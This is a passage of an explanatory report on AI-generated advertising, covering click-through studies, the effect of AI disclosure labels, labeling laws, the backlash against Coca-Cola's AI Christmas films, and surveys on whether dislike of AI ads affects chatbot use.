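People correctly associated strong colours with AI, as the tool's images were more colourful. But they mistook large faces for a sign of human work, since the tool tended to produce larger faces than human designers did.

### Do the 2023 images still matter?

Image models have improved a great deal since 2023, so Exner and colleagues remade 48 of the AI images with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024, to check whether their findings changed. On a scale from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated), the new images scored lower on average, though the difference for version 3.5 was of borderline statistical significance. Scores for individual images still ranged from 0.28 to about 0.75. The researchers concluded that some images would still look artificial even as the models improved.

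That check covers only how the images looked, because the researchers didn't run the new ones as advertisements. The models they used are also two years old. More recently, Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026) showed Americans commercials made with OpenAI's video model Sora 2. Only 25% of viewers were at least somewhat confident that AI had made the ones they saw.

If looking artificial held back the 2023 images, today's AI images should do better against human-made ones. But people's idea of what AI looks like also changes. A glossy portrait that people accepted as a photograph in 2023 might make them suspect AI now, even if a photographer took it.

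### Made by AI or edited by AI

A second study tested advertisements that the researchers had designed themselves. Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, of New York University and Emory University, compared three kinds. Human experts made the first. For the second, AI changed part of an expert's design, such as the background or a face. AI made the third from scratch. The abstract, which appears in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), reports a laboratory experiment and a field study. (Compass Lexecon is a consultancy that Ghose advises.)

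In the field study, the fully AI-made advertisements raised click-through rates by up to 19%, while the AI-edited ones did no better than the experts' originals. Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues had already found the same pattern, without a field test, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2024). They argue that a model editing someone else's picture has to work around a fixed layout, which makes the result look less realistic, whereas a model that starts from nothing can arrange the product, light and background together.

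The gain was even larger when AI also designed the packaging in the picture. This finding is of limited use to companies that don't want to change their existing packaging.

*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, gives the numbers behind the 19% gain. The test advertised beauty products on Google's advertising network and drew 4,026 clicks from 105,999 impressions. The click-through rate was 3.73% for the experts' advertisements and 4.44% for the fully AI-made ones. If the ten versions tested shared the impressions equally, and each of these two rates came from a single version, the confidence interval for the gain would run from about 5% to 33%.

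Even the lower end of that range is close to the top of Taboola's, where AI images did at most 6% better. But the Taboola comparisons cover 202 advertisers, selling everything from loans to garden furniture, who used an early tool as they saw fit, while Lee's team tested a few carefully prepared images for one type of product. A shampoo brand with a skilled team could reasonably hope for a result like Lee's, but Taboola's is a better guide to how people respond to AI-generated advertising in general.

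### Searching for the images people click

An AI system can also make hundreds of candidate images and learn which ones attract clicks. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested this on Instagram for a company that sells outdoor activities. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) summarises their paper in the journal *Marketing Science*.

| Source of the images | Average CTR |
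|---|---|
| AI system that learned from click data | 0.98% |
| AI system that chose the most attractive images | 0.78% |
| Professional designer | 0.65% |

The first system beat the designer by 51%, and the second beat the designer by 20%, so much of the larger gain came from learning what people clicked on. A designer might also improve a good deal by testing hundreds of drafts on the public, but that would take too long and cost too much, which gives AI a real advantage.

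The lead was much smaller 18 months later. The researchers tested the AI system's images again, without retraining it, against the company's current human-made campaign. The AI images had a CTR of 3.38%, 4% higher than the campaign's 3.24%, but the summary doesn't report whether the difference was statistically significant. Both CTRs were several times higher than in the first test. The company's designers may have improved, or the second test may have reached people who were about to book a trip anyway.

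AI also makes it cheap to address each customer separately. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes an experiment in which Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor sent WhatsApp advertisements for an Indian online shop to more than 21,000 people. Videos in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a message tailored to the customer had a click-through rate 9.4% higher than that of personalised images and 6.5% higher than that of a generic video. These comparisons measure the effects of video and personalisation more than the effect of AI. Each customer also received only one advertisement, and the researchers warn that the novelty of being addressed by name in a video could wear off.

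### Choosing between two advertisements

Some laboratory studies ask people to choose between human-made and AI-generated advertisements. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans one of each for an imaginary phone. Language models including GPT-5 wrote the AI versions' text, and Midjourney made the pictures. Each person saw a pair built around one of four kinds of appeal.

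Overall, 59% preferred the AI version. It did best when the advertisements appealed to expert authority (63%) or to the product's popularity (62.5%). When the advertisements stressed that the offer was running out, the two versions did about equally well. People called the AI texts "inspiring" and "professional" and liked how the pictures matched the words.

The experiment used only four pairs of advertisements, so the result depends heavily on how good the human-made ones were. One of the researchers also picked the AI versions from the output of three models. Preferring one of two phone advertisements doesn't show that a person would notice either of them on a news site.

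After participants had chosen an advertisement, the researchers asked them which one was AI-generated. Those who guessed correctly had chosen the AI version 21 percentage points less often. Meguellati and colleagues treat this as a penalty for detection, but the order of the questions allows another explanation. Participants who had just rejected an advertisement might have guessed that it was AI-generated because they disliked it. We also can't take literally the paper's statement that 29% of participants chose the AI version "despite knowing its origin", since the researchers asked about origin only after the choice.

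### What the 31.5% fall compares

Labeling an ad as AI-generated tests more directly whether people object to AI, because they don't have to guess how the ad was made. The best-known result comes from the same study by Lee's team. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that disclosing the use of AI reduced the click-through rate by 31.5%.

The researchers compared the labelled AI-generated advertisements with unlabelled human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Dataïads gives the same baseline, with the click-through rate falling from 3.73% to 2.56%. If these accounts are right, the 31.5% drop combines the effects of using AI and of adding the label.

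Adding a label to a fully AI-made advertisement might reduce its click-through rate (CTR) by about 42%, from 4.44% to 2.56%. This estimate is rough because the 2.56% comes from a labelled group that also included AI-edited advertisements, which had done less well to begin with.

Dataïads calls the 2.56% an "estimated" rate, so it may instead come from using a statistical model to estimate the effect of a label and applying that effect to the human baseline. In that case, the label itself lowers CTR by 31.5%, and a labelled, fully AI-made advertisement would have a CTR of about 3.0%. On either interpretation, the label more than cancels the gain from using AI. The abstract also says "*up to* 31.5%", which implies that some estimates were smaller, but most summaries omit "up to".

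### Other tests of disclosure

Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice also found a penalty for disclosing AI use. Across eight studies that combined data from Meta with experiments, disclosure lowered CTR by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. The relative size of that drop is impossible to judge without the starting rate. It would be about half of a CTR of 4.44%, but the average CTR on Taboola was only 0.71%, too low to fall by 2.23 points.

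Patil and Rice's explanation is that people took the label as a sign that the company had made little effort, and assumed that the product was poor as well. The penalty was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found a similar effect for ordinary TikTok posts. Labels reduced engagement because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort, and the drop was smaller when there were signs of greater effort.

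The main evidence against a penalty comes from MediaScience, an advertising research company. It showed AI-generated video advertisements to 900 Americans, with one of four labels or none. TV Technology reports that the labels made no significant difference to any measure, including which brand people chose. The table gives some of the results, as reported by Marketing Dive.

| Label | Realised that AI made it | Liked the advertisement | Positive about the brand |
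|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |
| Text, first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text, seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |

MediaScience's chief executive told advertisers that they need not fear the label. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it owns a platform for making AI videos, and the study is too small to support it fully. With about 180 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around ten percentage points, so the seven-point drop in opinion of the brand among those who saw the icon could be real or due to chance.

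A more serious problem is that so many people missed the labels. Even text that stayed on screen throughout raised awareness that AI had made the advertisement by only 13 percentage points. If all of those 13 people in 100 had turned against the brand as a result, the positive share would have fallen by around seven points, since about half of them would otherwise have been positive. That is still within the margin of error. The study shows that an inconspicuous label does little harm to a video advertisement, but not how people react once they have noticed and understood the label.

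The wording of a disclosure may also matter. Anton Holmer, Elias Jisborg and Thor Rosquist interviewed people aged 18 to 30 for a small pilot study, which MediaCat also describes. The interviewees trusted advertisements labelled "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than those labelled "fully AI-generated", which they found cheap and lazy. In the experiments in *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, clearly explaining what AI had contributed made people think better of an advertisement. A company that writes "AI generated the background, and our own designers did the rest" may therefore lose fewer customers than one that says only that its advertisement is AI-generated.

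The experiments suggest that people click on ads less when they notice a plain AI label. The size of the effect is uncertain, and 31.5% is a poor estimate for other products and formats.

### Where the law requires a label

Advertisers must sometimes disclose that they used AI in an ad. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (2026) lists the main disclosure rules.

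| Place | In effect from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated synthetic content |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Labels on synthetically generated information |
| Vietnam | May 2026 | Visible labels |
| New York State | 9 June 2026 | Disclosure of synthetic performers in advertisements |
| European Union | 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of deepfakes, and machine-readable marks |

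South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, with a one-year grace period before enforcement. California's law has applied to large providers of AI systems since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't require advertisers to show a label.

New York's law requires disclosure only for AI-generated figures that are meant to look like real people, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A shampoo commercial with a synthetic woman washing her hair needs a disclosure, but one that shows only an AI-generated bottle and beach doesn't.

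The European rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which became applicable in all 27 member states on 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *New Guide*, 2026). The Act does not require a visible label on every AI-generated advertisement, although news reports sometimes suggest that it does. It gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers have to add machine-readable marks, which viewers don't see, to what their systems produce, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

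Deployers are responsible for the visible label, which in advertising mainly applies to deepfakes. The European Commission's final guidelines extend that term to "plausibly existing subjects", according to European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A synthetic woman who resembles nobody in particular could therefore count as a deepfake if viewers would take her for a real person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

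Responsibility can also move from the brand to its agency. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, a company isn't a deployer if it only commissions an advertisement and has no control over how the agency uses AI.

The IAB, the advertising trade association, published voluntary guidance in August 2026 that recommends labels only where AI could mislead people about something important. It cites the 31.5% fall as a reason not to label everything, and notes that when some advertisements carry a label, people may find the unlabelled ones more believable than they should.

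These laws could change the size of the penalty, because people in the experiments saw the label when it was still unusual. Once it appears on half the advertisements in their feeds, people may stop noticing it, as many have with cookie notices, or they may learn to look for it and avoid brands whose advertisements carry it. Researchers would need to repeat the tests over several years to find out.

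### What clicks leave out

Most advertisers want clicks to lead to sales. At the rates in Lee's field test, 100,000 impressions would bring 3,730 clicks for a human-made advertisement and 4,440 for an AI-made one. If 2% of the people who clicked on the human-made advertisement bought something, it would make about 75 sales. The AI-made one would make about the same number if 1.7% of the people who clicked on it bought something. That could easily happen if a beautiful picture attracted people who then found the real bottle disappointing.

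Evidence on purchases is limited. In the Taboola campaigns that aimed for sales, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The estimate favoured AI images by about 18%, with a confidence interval from 5% worse to 46% better. That interval rules out a large loss but not a small one. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer in which AI-rewritten product titles in Google advertisements had no significant effect on sales.

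Ipsos took ten commercials by major brands, used Google's Gemini to work out the brief behind each one, and had Sora 2 make a new commercial from each brief without human editing. About 3,000 people watched the commercials amid distractions. The human-made ones scored 14% higher on predicted short-term sales and 17% higher on the long-term health of the brand.

Those scores are predictions based on what viewers remembered and felt. Ipsos says it has checked its method against real sales many times, but it also sells the test. The comparison also put the AI commercials at a disadvantage, because professional teams had made the originals and some viewers may have seen them before. Nobody told the viewers which commercials were AI-generated, and most didn't suspect it, so much of the gap probably came from weaker commercials rather than from objections to AI. A weakness like this might not show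 up in click data if it reduces what people remember a month later.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who don't click. On Taboola, about 993 of every 1,000 impressions ended without a click. The data don't distinguish people who didn't notice the advertisement from people who found it creepy and resolved to avoid the brand.

Suppose a shampoo brand shows an AI-generated advertisement to a million people, and the click-through rate rises from 0.65% to 0.76%. The brand gains 1,100 clicks. If 1% of the people who didn't click think less of the brand afterwards, that is nearly 10,000 people, but the campaign would still look successful when measured by clicks. Whether the brand gains or loses overall depends on how much less those people buy, and for how long.

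A company could test how AI-generated advertising affects its brand by randomly assigning similar towns to an AI-generated campaign, a human-made one or none, and comparing residents' purchases over the following year. Labeling the advertisements as AI-generated in half of the AI towns would also show how disclosure affects sales. None of the experiments described here used this design, so we know much more about who clicks on AI-generated advertisements than about how they affect a brand.

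## Campaigns that drew protest

Coca-Cola used AI to remake its best-known Christmas commercial in 2024 and again in 2025. Critics mocked the films both times, but ordinary viewers gave them top marks in tests and the company's sales kept growing. In 2026 Coca-Cola replaced them in the United States with a film of real people celebrating the season. Judging by the test scores and sales, the protest did the company no harm, but the 2026 film suggests that Coca-Cola backed down because of it.

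### Four measures of damage

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and tone of online comment | How many people cared enough to post | Viewers who said nothing, and whether those who posted were customers |
| Scores from advertisement-testing firms | How ordinary viewers respond to the film itself | How they would respond if they knew that AI had made it |
| Sales and brand tracking (repeated surveys about a brand) | Whether people bought less or thought less of the company | Small or slow losses, which prices, new products and the economy can hide |
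| The company's later conduct | Whether it thought the approach worth repeating | Its reasons, which it may not give |

Coca-Cola is the best case for comparing these measures, because there is public evidence on most of them.

### The films and their critics

Coca-Cola's 1995 commercial "Holidays Are Coming" shows a convoy of lit-up red lorries driving through the snow. In 2024 the company had three AI studios each make a new version, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated 'Holidays Are Coming' Coca-Cola ad looks festive but feels artificial*. Coca-Cola disclosed the use of AI in small, easily missed text near the start of the main television version.

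The animator Alex Hirsch joked that Coca-Cola's red represented the "blood of out-of-work artists", as DT Next's *Coca-Cola’s Holiday Ads Trade the ‘Real Thing’ for Generative AI* reported. Coca-Cola hid the comments on its YouTube video after a largely negative response, according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*.

Coca-Cola released two more AI versions of its Christmas ad in November 2025, with animals watching the lorries pass. John (2025) complained in *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* that the lorry had a different shape in every frame.

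Critics objected to visible mistakes, to the loss of work for artists, and to using a machine to make a film about human warmth, and better software can fix only the mistakes. Creative Bloq's *What brands can learn from Coca-Cola's terrible AI Christmas ad* judged the 2025 backlash even stronger than the first, although Coca-Cola had boasted that the new film was much better. That suggests higher quality won't end the protests, but Creative Bloq is a design website, and many of its readers have their own work at stake.

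Coca-Cola defended the films by citing the wider audience's response. Islam ElDessouky, its head of creative strategy, told Food Dive in 2025 that the new version was "one of our top-tested ads in history" and that most people don't look at the technology behind a story. He said the company would "keep going at it" because AI was delivering business results. AI also cut production time to 30 days, from the year a holiday commercial took before, according to Stash's *Is this Coke Holiday Spot the Best Pepsi Ad of All Time?*

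### What people posted

Three firms measured online reaction to the 2025 campaign and got very different results. John reported the figures from Sprout Social, and Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025) gave those from CARMA and Truescope. CARMA's neutral shares in the table are 100% minus the other two shares.

| Firm | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
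|---|---|---|---|
| CARMA, before the launch | 23.8% | 44.8% | 31.4% |
| CARMA, after the launch | 10.2% | 57.8% | 32% |
| Truescope | not given | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| Sprout Social | 61% | not given | not given |

In CARMA's data, 32% of the conversation was negative after the campaign began, only slightly higher than before. The larger change was in positive posts, whose share fell by more than half, mostly because the share of neutral posts grew. Some of the neutral posts may have come from people discussing AI in advertising without taking a side.

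The firms probably collected different posts and classified them by different rules. Sprout Social may have left out neutral posts, but that wouldn't explain the whole gap, because CARMA's positive share would be only 24% even without them. Software could also easily mistake sarcasm for praise, such as a post calling the film the best Pepsi advertisement ever made.

Sprout Social counted 38,752 messages about Coca-Cola's Christmas film. Even if each came from a different American, about one American in 9,000 would have posted. The British department store John Lewis drew nearly 21,000 posts for its Christmas advertisement, and 83% of the sentiment was positive, according to Warrant's *Coca-Cola Leads 2025 Christmas Ads Conversation Despite Mixed Reception* (2025). Coca-Cola got more attention but less goodwill, and none of these figures measure what the people who posted later bought.

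### What viewers said in tests

Ad-testing firms ask a sample of viewers how a commercial makes them feel, then use the answers to predict sales. Most of these firms rated Coca-Cola's AI films very highly.

| Film | Firm | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | System1 | 5.9 stars | 5.9 for the original film in 2023 |
| 2024 | iSpot | 68% likely to buy | 60% for soft-drink commercials |
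| 2024 | DAIVID | Less intense positive emotion than the industry norm | Higher for a 2020 version made without AI |
| 2025 | System1 | 5.9 stars | 4.6 on average for early Christmas advertisements |
| 2025 | Zappi | 55% felt mainly love | 27% for a typical advertisement |

System1's result is the most quoted. Its scale stops at 5.9, according to Ads of Brands' *System1* (2025), and LBBOnline (2023) reported that the human-made original had already reached that maximum. The scale therefore can't show whether the AI versions were worse. If the original deserved a 6.5 and the remake a 6.0, both would score 5.9.

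Much of the score is also due to the lorries, the music and Santa Claus, which Coca-Cola has used for decades. MediaPost noted that some viewers may have mistaken the 2024 film for the original.

System1 didn't tell its 2024 viewers that the film used AI. Only 3% of them felt contempt, the one negative emotion it recorded, and one viewer said the film looked AI-generated. In 2025 a few viewers criticised the AI, but most simply enjoyed the animals, according to System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love*. The firm still thought the brand was wise not to mention AI in the advertisement. These scores are good evidence that people liked watching the films, but they don't measure how the same people would feel after reading about the protest. The experiments with labels suggest that some would think less of the films.

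DAIVID's lower score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm uses AI to predict viewers' emotions. Search Engine Journal's *Coca-Cola’s AI Holiday Campaign Fails To Engage Viewers Emotionally* (2024) reports DAIVID's prediction that the 2020 version would make 33% of viewers feel intense warmth. The firm predicted that the best AI version would be 38% less likely to do so, or about 20% of viewers. It also predicted that the AI films would produce two to three times the usual craving for a drink, probably because they included close-ups of someone opening a cold Coke.

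iSpot found a less positive response among viewers aged 16 to 20, who were also more likely to lose interest in the 2024 film. That fits the polls in which young adults are the most hostile to AI-generated advertising. But only 8% of the sentiment in viewers' comments was negative.

Zappi's *Emotional Ads, Classic Characters and AI* (2025) rated Coca-Cola's 2025 film the most distinctive of the advertisements it analysed. Zappi's announcement gives predicted sales scores for the three other American advertisements it describes, but not for Coca-Cola's. The highest American score, 95 out of 100, went to the nut brand Planters.

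### Did people buy less Coke?

Coca-Cola sold more drinks during both AI Christmas campaigns than a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2024, sales volume rose by 2% worldwide and 1% in North America, according to Georgia CEO's *Coca-Cola's Demand Recovery, Higher prices Drive Surprise Revenue Jump* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, Coca-Cola reported growth of 1% both worldwide and in North America. The company also gained market share by value in both quarters.

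Those totals include water, juice and coffee, so the figures for drinks sold under the Coca-Cola name are more useful. The volume of those drinks grew by 1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and rose in every region. In North America it fell over the full year, so the brand did better there during the AI campaign than in the rest of the year.

The company also introduced a vanilla-flavoured holiday Coke that season, and executives named it among the new products that contributed to growth, according to AllMind AI's *KO Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The campaign also included lorry tours, shop displays and a more traditional film, "A Holiday Memory". Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the AI films from the effects of the new drink and the rest of the campaign.

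Rounding could also hide a moderate boycott. Suppose 2% of North American customers had given up Coca-Cola's drinks for all of December 2025. Because December is one of the quarter's three months, quarterly volume would have been about 0.7% lower. If volume would otherwise have grown by 1.4%, it would have grown by 0.7%, and the company would have reported 1% either way.

The sales figures therefore rule out a large, immediate loss but not a small one. They also can't confirm ElDessouky's claim that AI was delivering business results. He told Food Dive that the company checks whether its campaigns lead to purchases, but he gave no figures.

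### "Enjoy Joy"

In November 2026 Coca-Cola released "Enjoy Joy", a film of friends and families celebrating the holidays, with one version for the general American market and one for Hispanic viewers. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) described the film as a change of course after the backlash. *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (Reason Why, 2026), from the Spanish trade press, reported that the company had decided against an AI film after the public's lukewarm response.

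Coca-Cola itself didn't give that reason when it announced the campaign. Coca-Cola's *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026) doesn't mention AI or the criticism, but quotes an executive on finding new ways to be part of the season while keeping what people have always loved about the brand.

Coca-Cola may have had other reasons for the change. A third remake of the same commercial in three years might have bored people. The lead agency also changed, from VML for the 2025 campaign to Ogilvy for the 2026 film. The change is also smaller than the headlines suggest, because the 2025 campaign already included "A Holiday Memory" alongside the AI films. The announcement covers only the United States, so it doesn't show what Coca-Cola is running elsewhere.

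Still, the protest probably played a part. A year earlier, Coca-Cola was calling the AI version one of its best-tested advertisements ever and promising to continue, and companies don't usually drop a film like that without a reason. Executives may have decided that a third winter of bad press wasn't worth it, even if it didn't hurt sales. But the company had released new AI films in 2025 after the first protest, so criticism alone doesn't explain the decision.

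Coca-Cola doesn't seem to have given up AI in its other advertising. *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) describes the company as recalibrating how it uses the technology. In late October 2026, Creative Bloq's website was promoting an article that called a Halloween ad for Fanta, a Coca-Cola brand, "AI slop", meaning careless, mass-produced AI content. If that description is right, Coca-Cola has taken AI out of its most closely watched American commercial but still uses it in others.

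### Withdrawn campaigns

Two other companies reportedly backed down much faster. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated Christmas commercial in which people tripped, burned food and struggled through family gatherings. The fashion house Valentino posted an AI-generated video in which models emerged from handbags and human arms twisted into its logo. The educational publisher McGraw Hill reports that both pulled their campaigns after complaints.

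Some viewers of the McDonald's commercial disliked its gloomy view of Christmas and might have complained about the same script with human actors. Valentino drew criticism even though it had labelled its video as AI-generated. Many viewers thought the video looked cheap for a brand known for craftsmanship.

Withdrawing a commercial shows that a company expected more trouble from keeping it than from dropping it. That decision can be easy, because a Christmas commercial has only a few weeks left to run in mid-December and a brand can delete an Instagram video in seconds. We can't tell from either withdrawal whether sales of burgers or handbags fell.

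The protests continued in 2026. In November, Kotas (2026) reported in *Weihnachtskampagnen der Luxusmarken* that Gucci, Prada and Dior were relying on big names and nostalgia for Christmas, but that one luxury campaign had met an AI "shitstorm", the usual German word for a wave of online anger. So people hadn't just got used to AI in luxury advertising, though anger early in the season isn't evidence of how Christmas sales went.

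### Does handmade sell?

Other brands promote their advertisements as made by people. Dove, the soap brand, promised in 2024 never to use AI-generated images in place of real women. Aerie, an American underwear and clothing brand, promised in 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. Both had already used unretouched photos of women in their advertisements for years, so a rise in their sales would be hard to attribute to their promises about AI.

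Levi's made its 2026 holiday commercial with clay figures, which animators move slightly between frames. According to Karlovitch (2026), in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*, each second of the 60-second film took four hours to shoot, or 240 hours in all. Prada had its celebrity ambassadors drawn by hand into cartoon worlds, under a director who began at Disney in the 1970s. Creative Bloq called the campaign a lesson for Coca-Cola in *Prada's hand-drawn holiday campaign is an utter joy*.

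Both campaigns are only a few weeks old, and praise from a design website isn't evidence of sales. Even good Christmas results would prove little, because the campaign after a disappointing one often does better whatever its style. Levi's chief executive said its previous campaign, for the back-to-school season, had brought in less demand than expected.

Handmade films also have to earn back their extra cost. If one costs $500,000 more than an AI version, and the company makes $25 on each pair of jeans, it has to sell 20,000 more pairs to break even. Levi's or Prada might reasonably accept that because their customers pay partly for careful work, but the choice would be much harder for a brand of bin bags.

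There are some signs of a wider taste for handmade things. Crawford cites the research firm Spate, which tracks searches on Google, TikTok and Instagram and rates the popularity of "craft night" as medium and "AI slop" as low. Few people seem to be searching for "AI slop", even though they are said to be tired of it. Interest in craft nights also doesn't show that people will pay more for jeans because the advertising features a clay yeti.

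A company could test whether the handmade claim increases sales by showing the same hand-drawn film in similar towns and telling viewers in only half of those towns that artists drew every frame. None of the four brands has published such a test.

### The advertisements nobody noticed

News about AI advertising gives a distorted picture because journalists mostly write about the advertisements that people noticed and disliked. If companies ran 10,000 AI-made campaigns in a year and 20 of them caused an outcry, the failure rate would be 0.2%, but someone who followed the subject only in the news might see only the 20 that failed.

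This selection problem affects the explanations as well as the count. Testing whether AI images fail because they look creepy would require examining the other 9,980 campaigns too, since many may have looked just as odd without anyone objecting.

Coca-Cola's record with AI is mixed. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) contrasts the mocked 2025 film with Create Real Magic, an AI platform the company launched in 2023, which consumers enjoyed. The researchers argue that AI has to suit an advertisement's theme. A Christmas film about tradition and togetherness may be one of the worst places to use it.

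Critics also expect more of rich companies. The Creative Bloq writer who praised Prada could understand a struggling local shop using AI to save money, but not a company valued at $400 billion doing so. A small business is therefore less likely to face a protest like the one against Coca-Cola, though it might find one harder to survive.

A lack of protest doesn't prove that a campaign succeeded, either. An AI-made advertisement that bores everyone will not cause an outcry, and its maker has no reason to publicise the poor result. Campaigns that drew no protest probably include many that worked and many that wasted money.

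### How much advertising uses AI

Pulse's *Faster, Cheaper, AI-Made* (2025) reports that trade groups estimated generative AI played some part in 30% of digital advertisements in 2025, and expected the share to approach 40% by 2026. These advertisements include social media videos and commercials on internet-connected televisions.

The estimate covers advertisements "created or enhanced" with AI, which includes films made entirely by a video model and, presumably, ordinary photographs with an AI-generated background. The 2026 figure is a forecast the industry made in 2025, before that winter's protests, so it can't show how companies responded to them.

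The clearest evidence of continued growth comes from the IAB's two surveys, in which the share of advertising executives using AI for creative work rose to 83%. The first Coca-Cola protest took place between the surveys and evidently didn't stop that growth. AI use might have grown faster without the protests, but we can't observe that.

Protest may have had more influence on where companies use AI. A brand that wants to avoid Coca-Cola's trouble can hire actors for its Christmas film and use AI to produce the hundreds of small product advertisements that run beside it. Critics would have much less to object to, and the share of advertising made with AI would keep rising.

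## Whether dislike of AI advertising reduces use of AI

If two surveys from 2026 are accurate, at least 32% of Americans under 30 both use AI chatbots and dislike AI-generated advertising. Disliking the advertisements therefore doesn't stop everyone from using chatbots, but it could still lead some people to use them less or switch to another company's chatbot.

### How much the two groups overlap

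In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 said they used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). In May, Gallup found that 66% of the same age group felt negative about businesses using AI to create advertisements. Together, these figures imply that at least 32% of adults under 30 use chatbots and also feel negative about this use of AI, because even if all of the 34% who don't feel negative use chatbots, the remaining users must come from those who do.

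The maximum is the smaller of the two percentages.

| Age | Use chatbots | Negative about AI-generated advertising | Minimum who are both | Maximum who are both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66% | 66% | 32% | 66% |
| 30 to 49 | 61% | 51% | 12% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 42% | 38% | 0% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 46% | 0% | 23% |
| All adults | 49% | 49% | 0% | 49% |

Only the first and last rows compare identical age groups. Gallup's other groups start at 30, 45 and 60, so the rows between them are approximate. The calculation also assumes that neither percentage changed much between February and May, and it does not account for sampling error. If both figures for young adults were five points too high, the minimum would be 22%.

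Pew's 66% includes anyone who ever uses a chatbot. Only 31% of young adults use one daily, and 31 plus 66 is less than 100, so in principle every daily user could be happy with AI-generated advertising. That's very unlikely, but ruling it out would require asking the same people both questions in one survey, and Gallup's article doesn't separate AI users from non-users.

### What users think of AI

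Some surveys compare users' and non-users' opinions of AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups about 1,300 US adults by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it from once to a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

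| Expected AI to harm | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The creative arts | 41% | 46% | 41% |

Heavy users were much less negative about AI's overall effect on the country, but they expected harm to jobs, privacy and the arts about as often as people who didn't use AI at all. Many people evidently rely on a product they think will put others out of work. Some of them very likely dislike AI-generated advertising, though Annenberg didn't ask about it.

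People can also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to help. Yet 30% said chatbots helped their own productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, that 30% is about six in ten users.

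Anger is more closely tied to use. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, found that AI made 18% of daily users angry, compared with 59% of those who never used it. Anger may keep people away from AI, or using AI may make them less angry, and a single survey can't show which.

In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of non-users cited a lack of interest as a reason, 79% cited concern about their personal information and 76% cited distrust of the answers. Respondents could choose among only five reasons, and harm to artists or jobs wasn't one of them, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

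### Young people's use and feelings

If dislike of AI strongly reduced its use, we would expect young Americans to have begun giving it up. The table compares the share of adults under 30 who have used ChatGPT (Pew Research Center, 2026) with the share who think AI does more harm than good (Gallup).

| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
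| Think AI does more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Between 2024 and 2026, use rose by 18 points and the harm figure by 20. But in the last year of that period, the harm figure rose by 11 points and use by only three. Growing dislike may have slowed the spread of ChatGPT, but growth also tends to slow once most of a group has tried a product. Pew also changed the wording of its question in 2026, which makes the comparison with the previous year less reliable.

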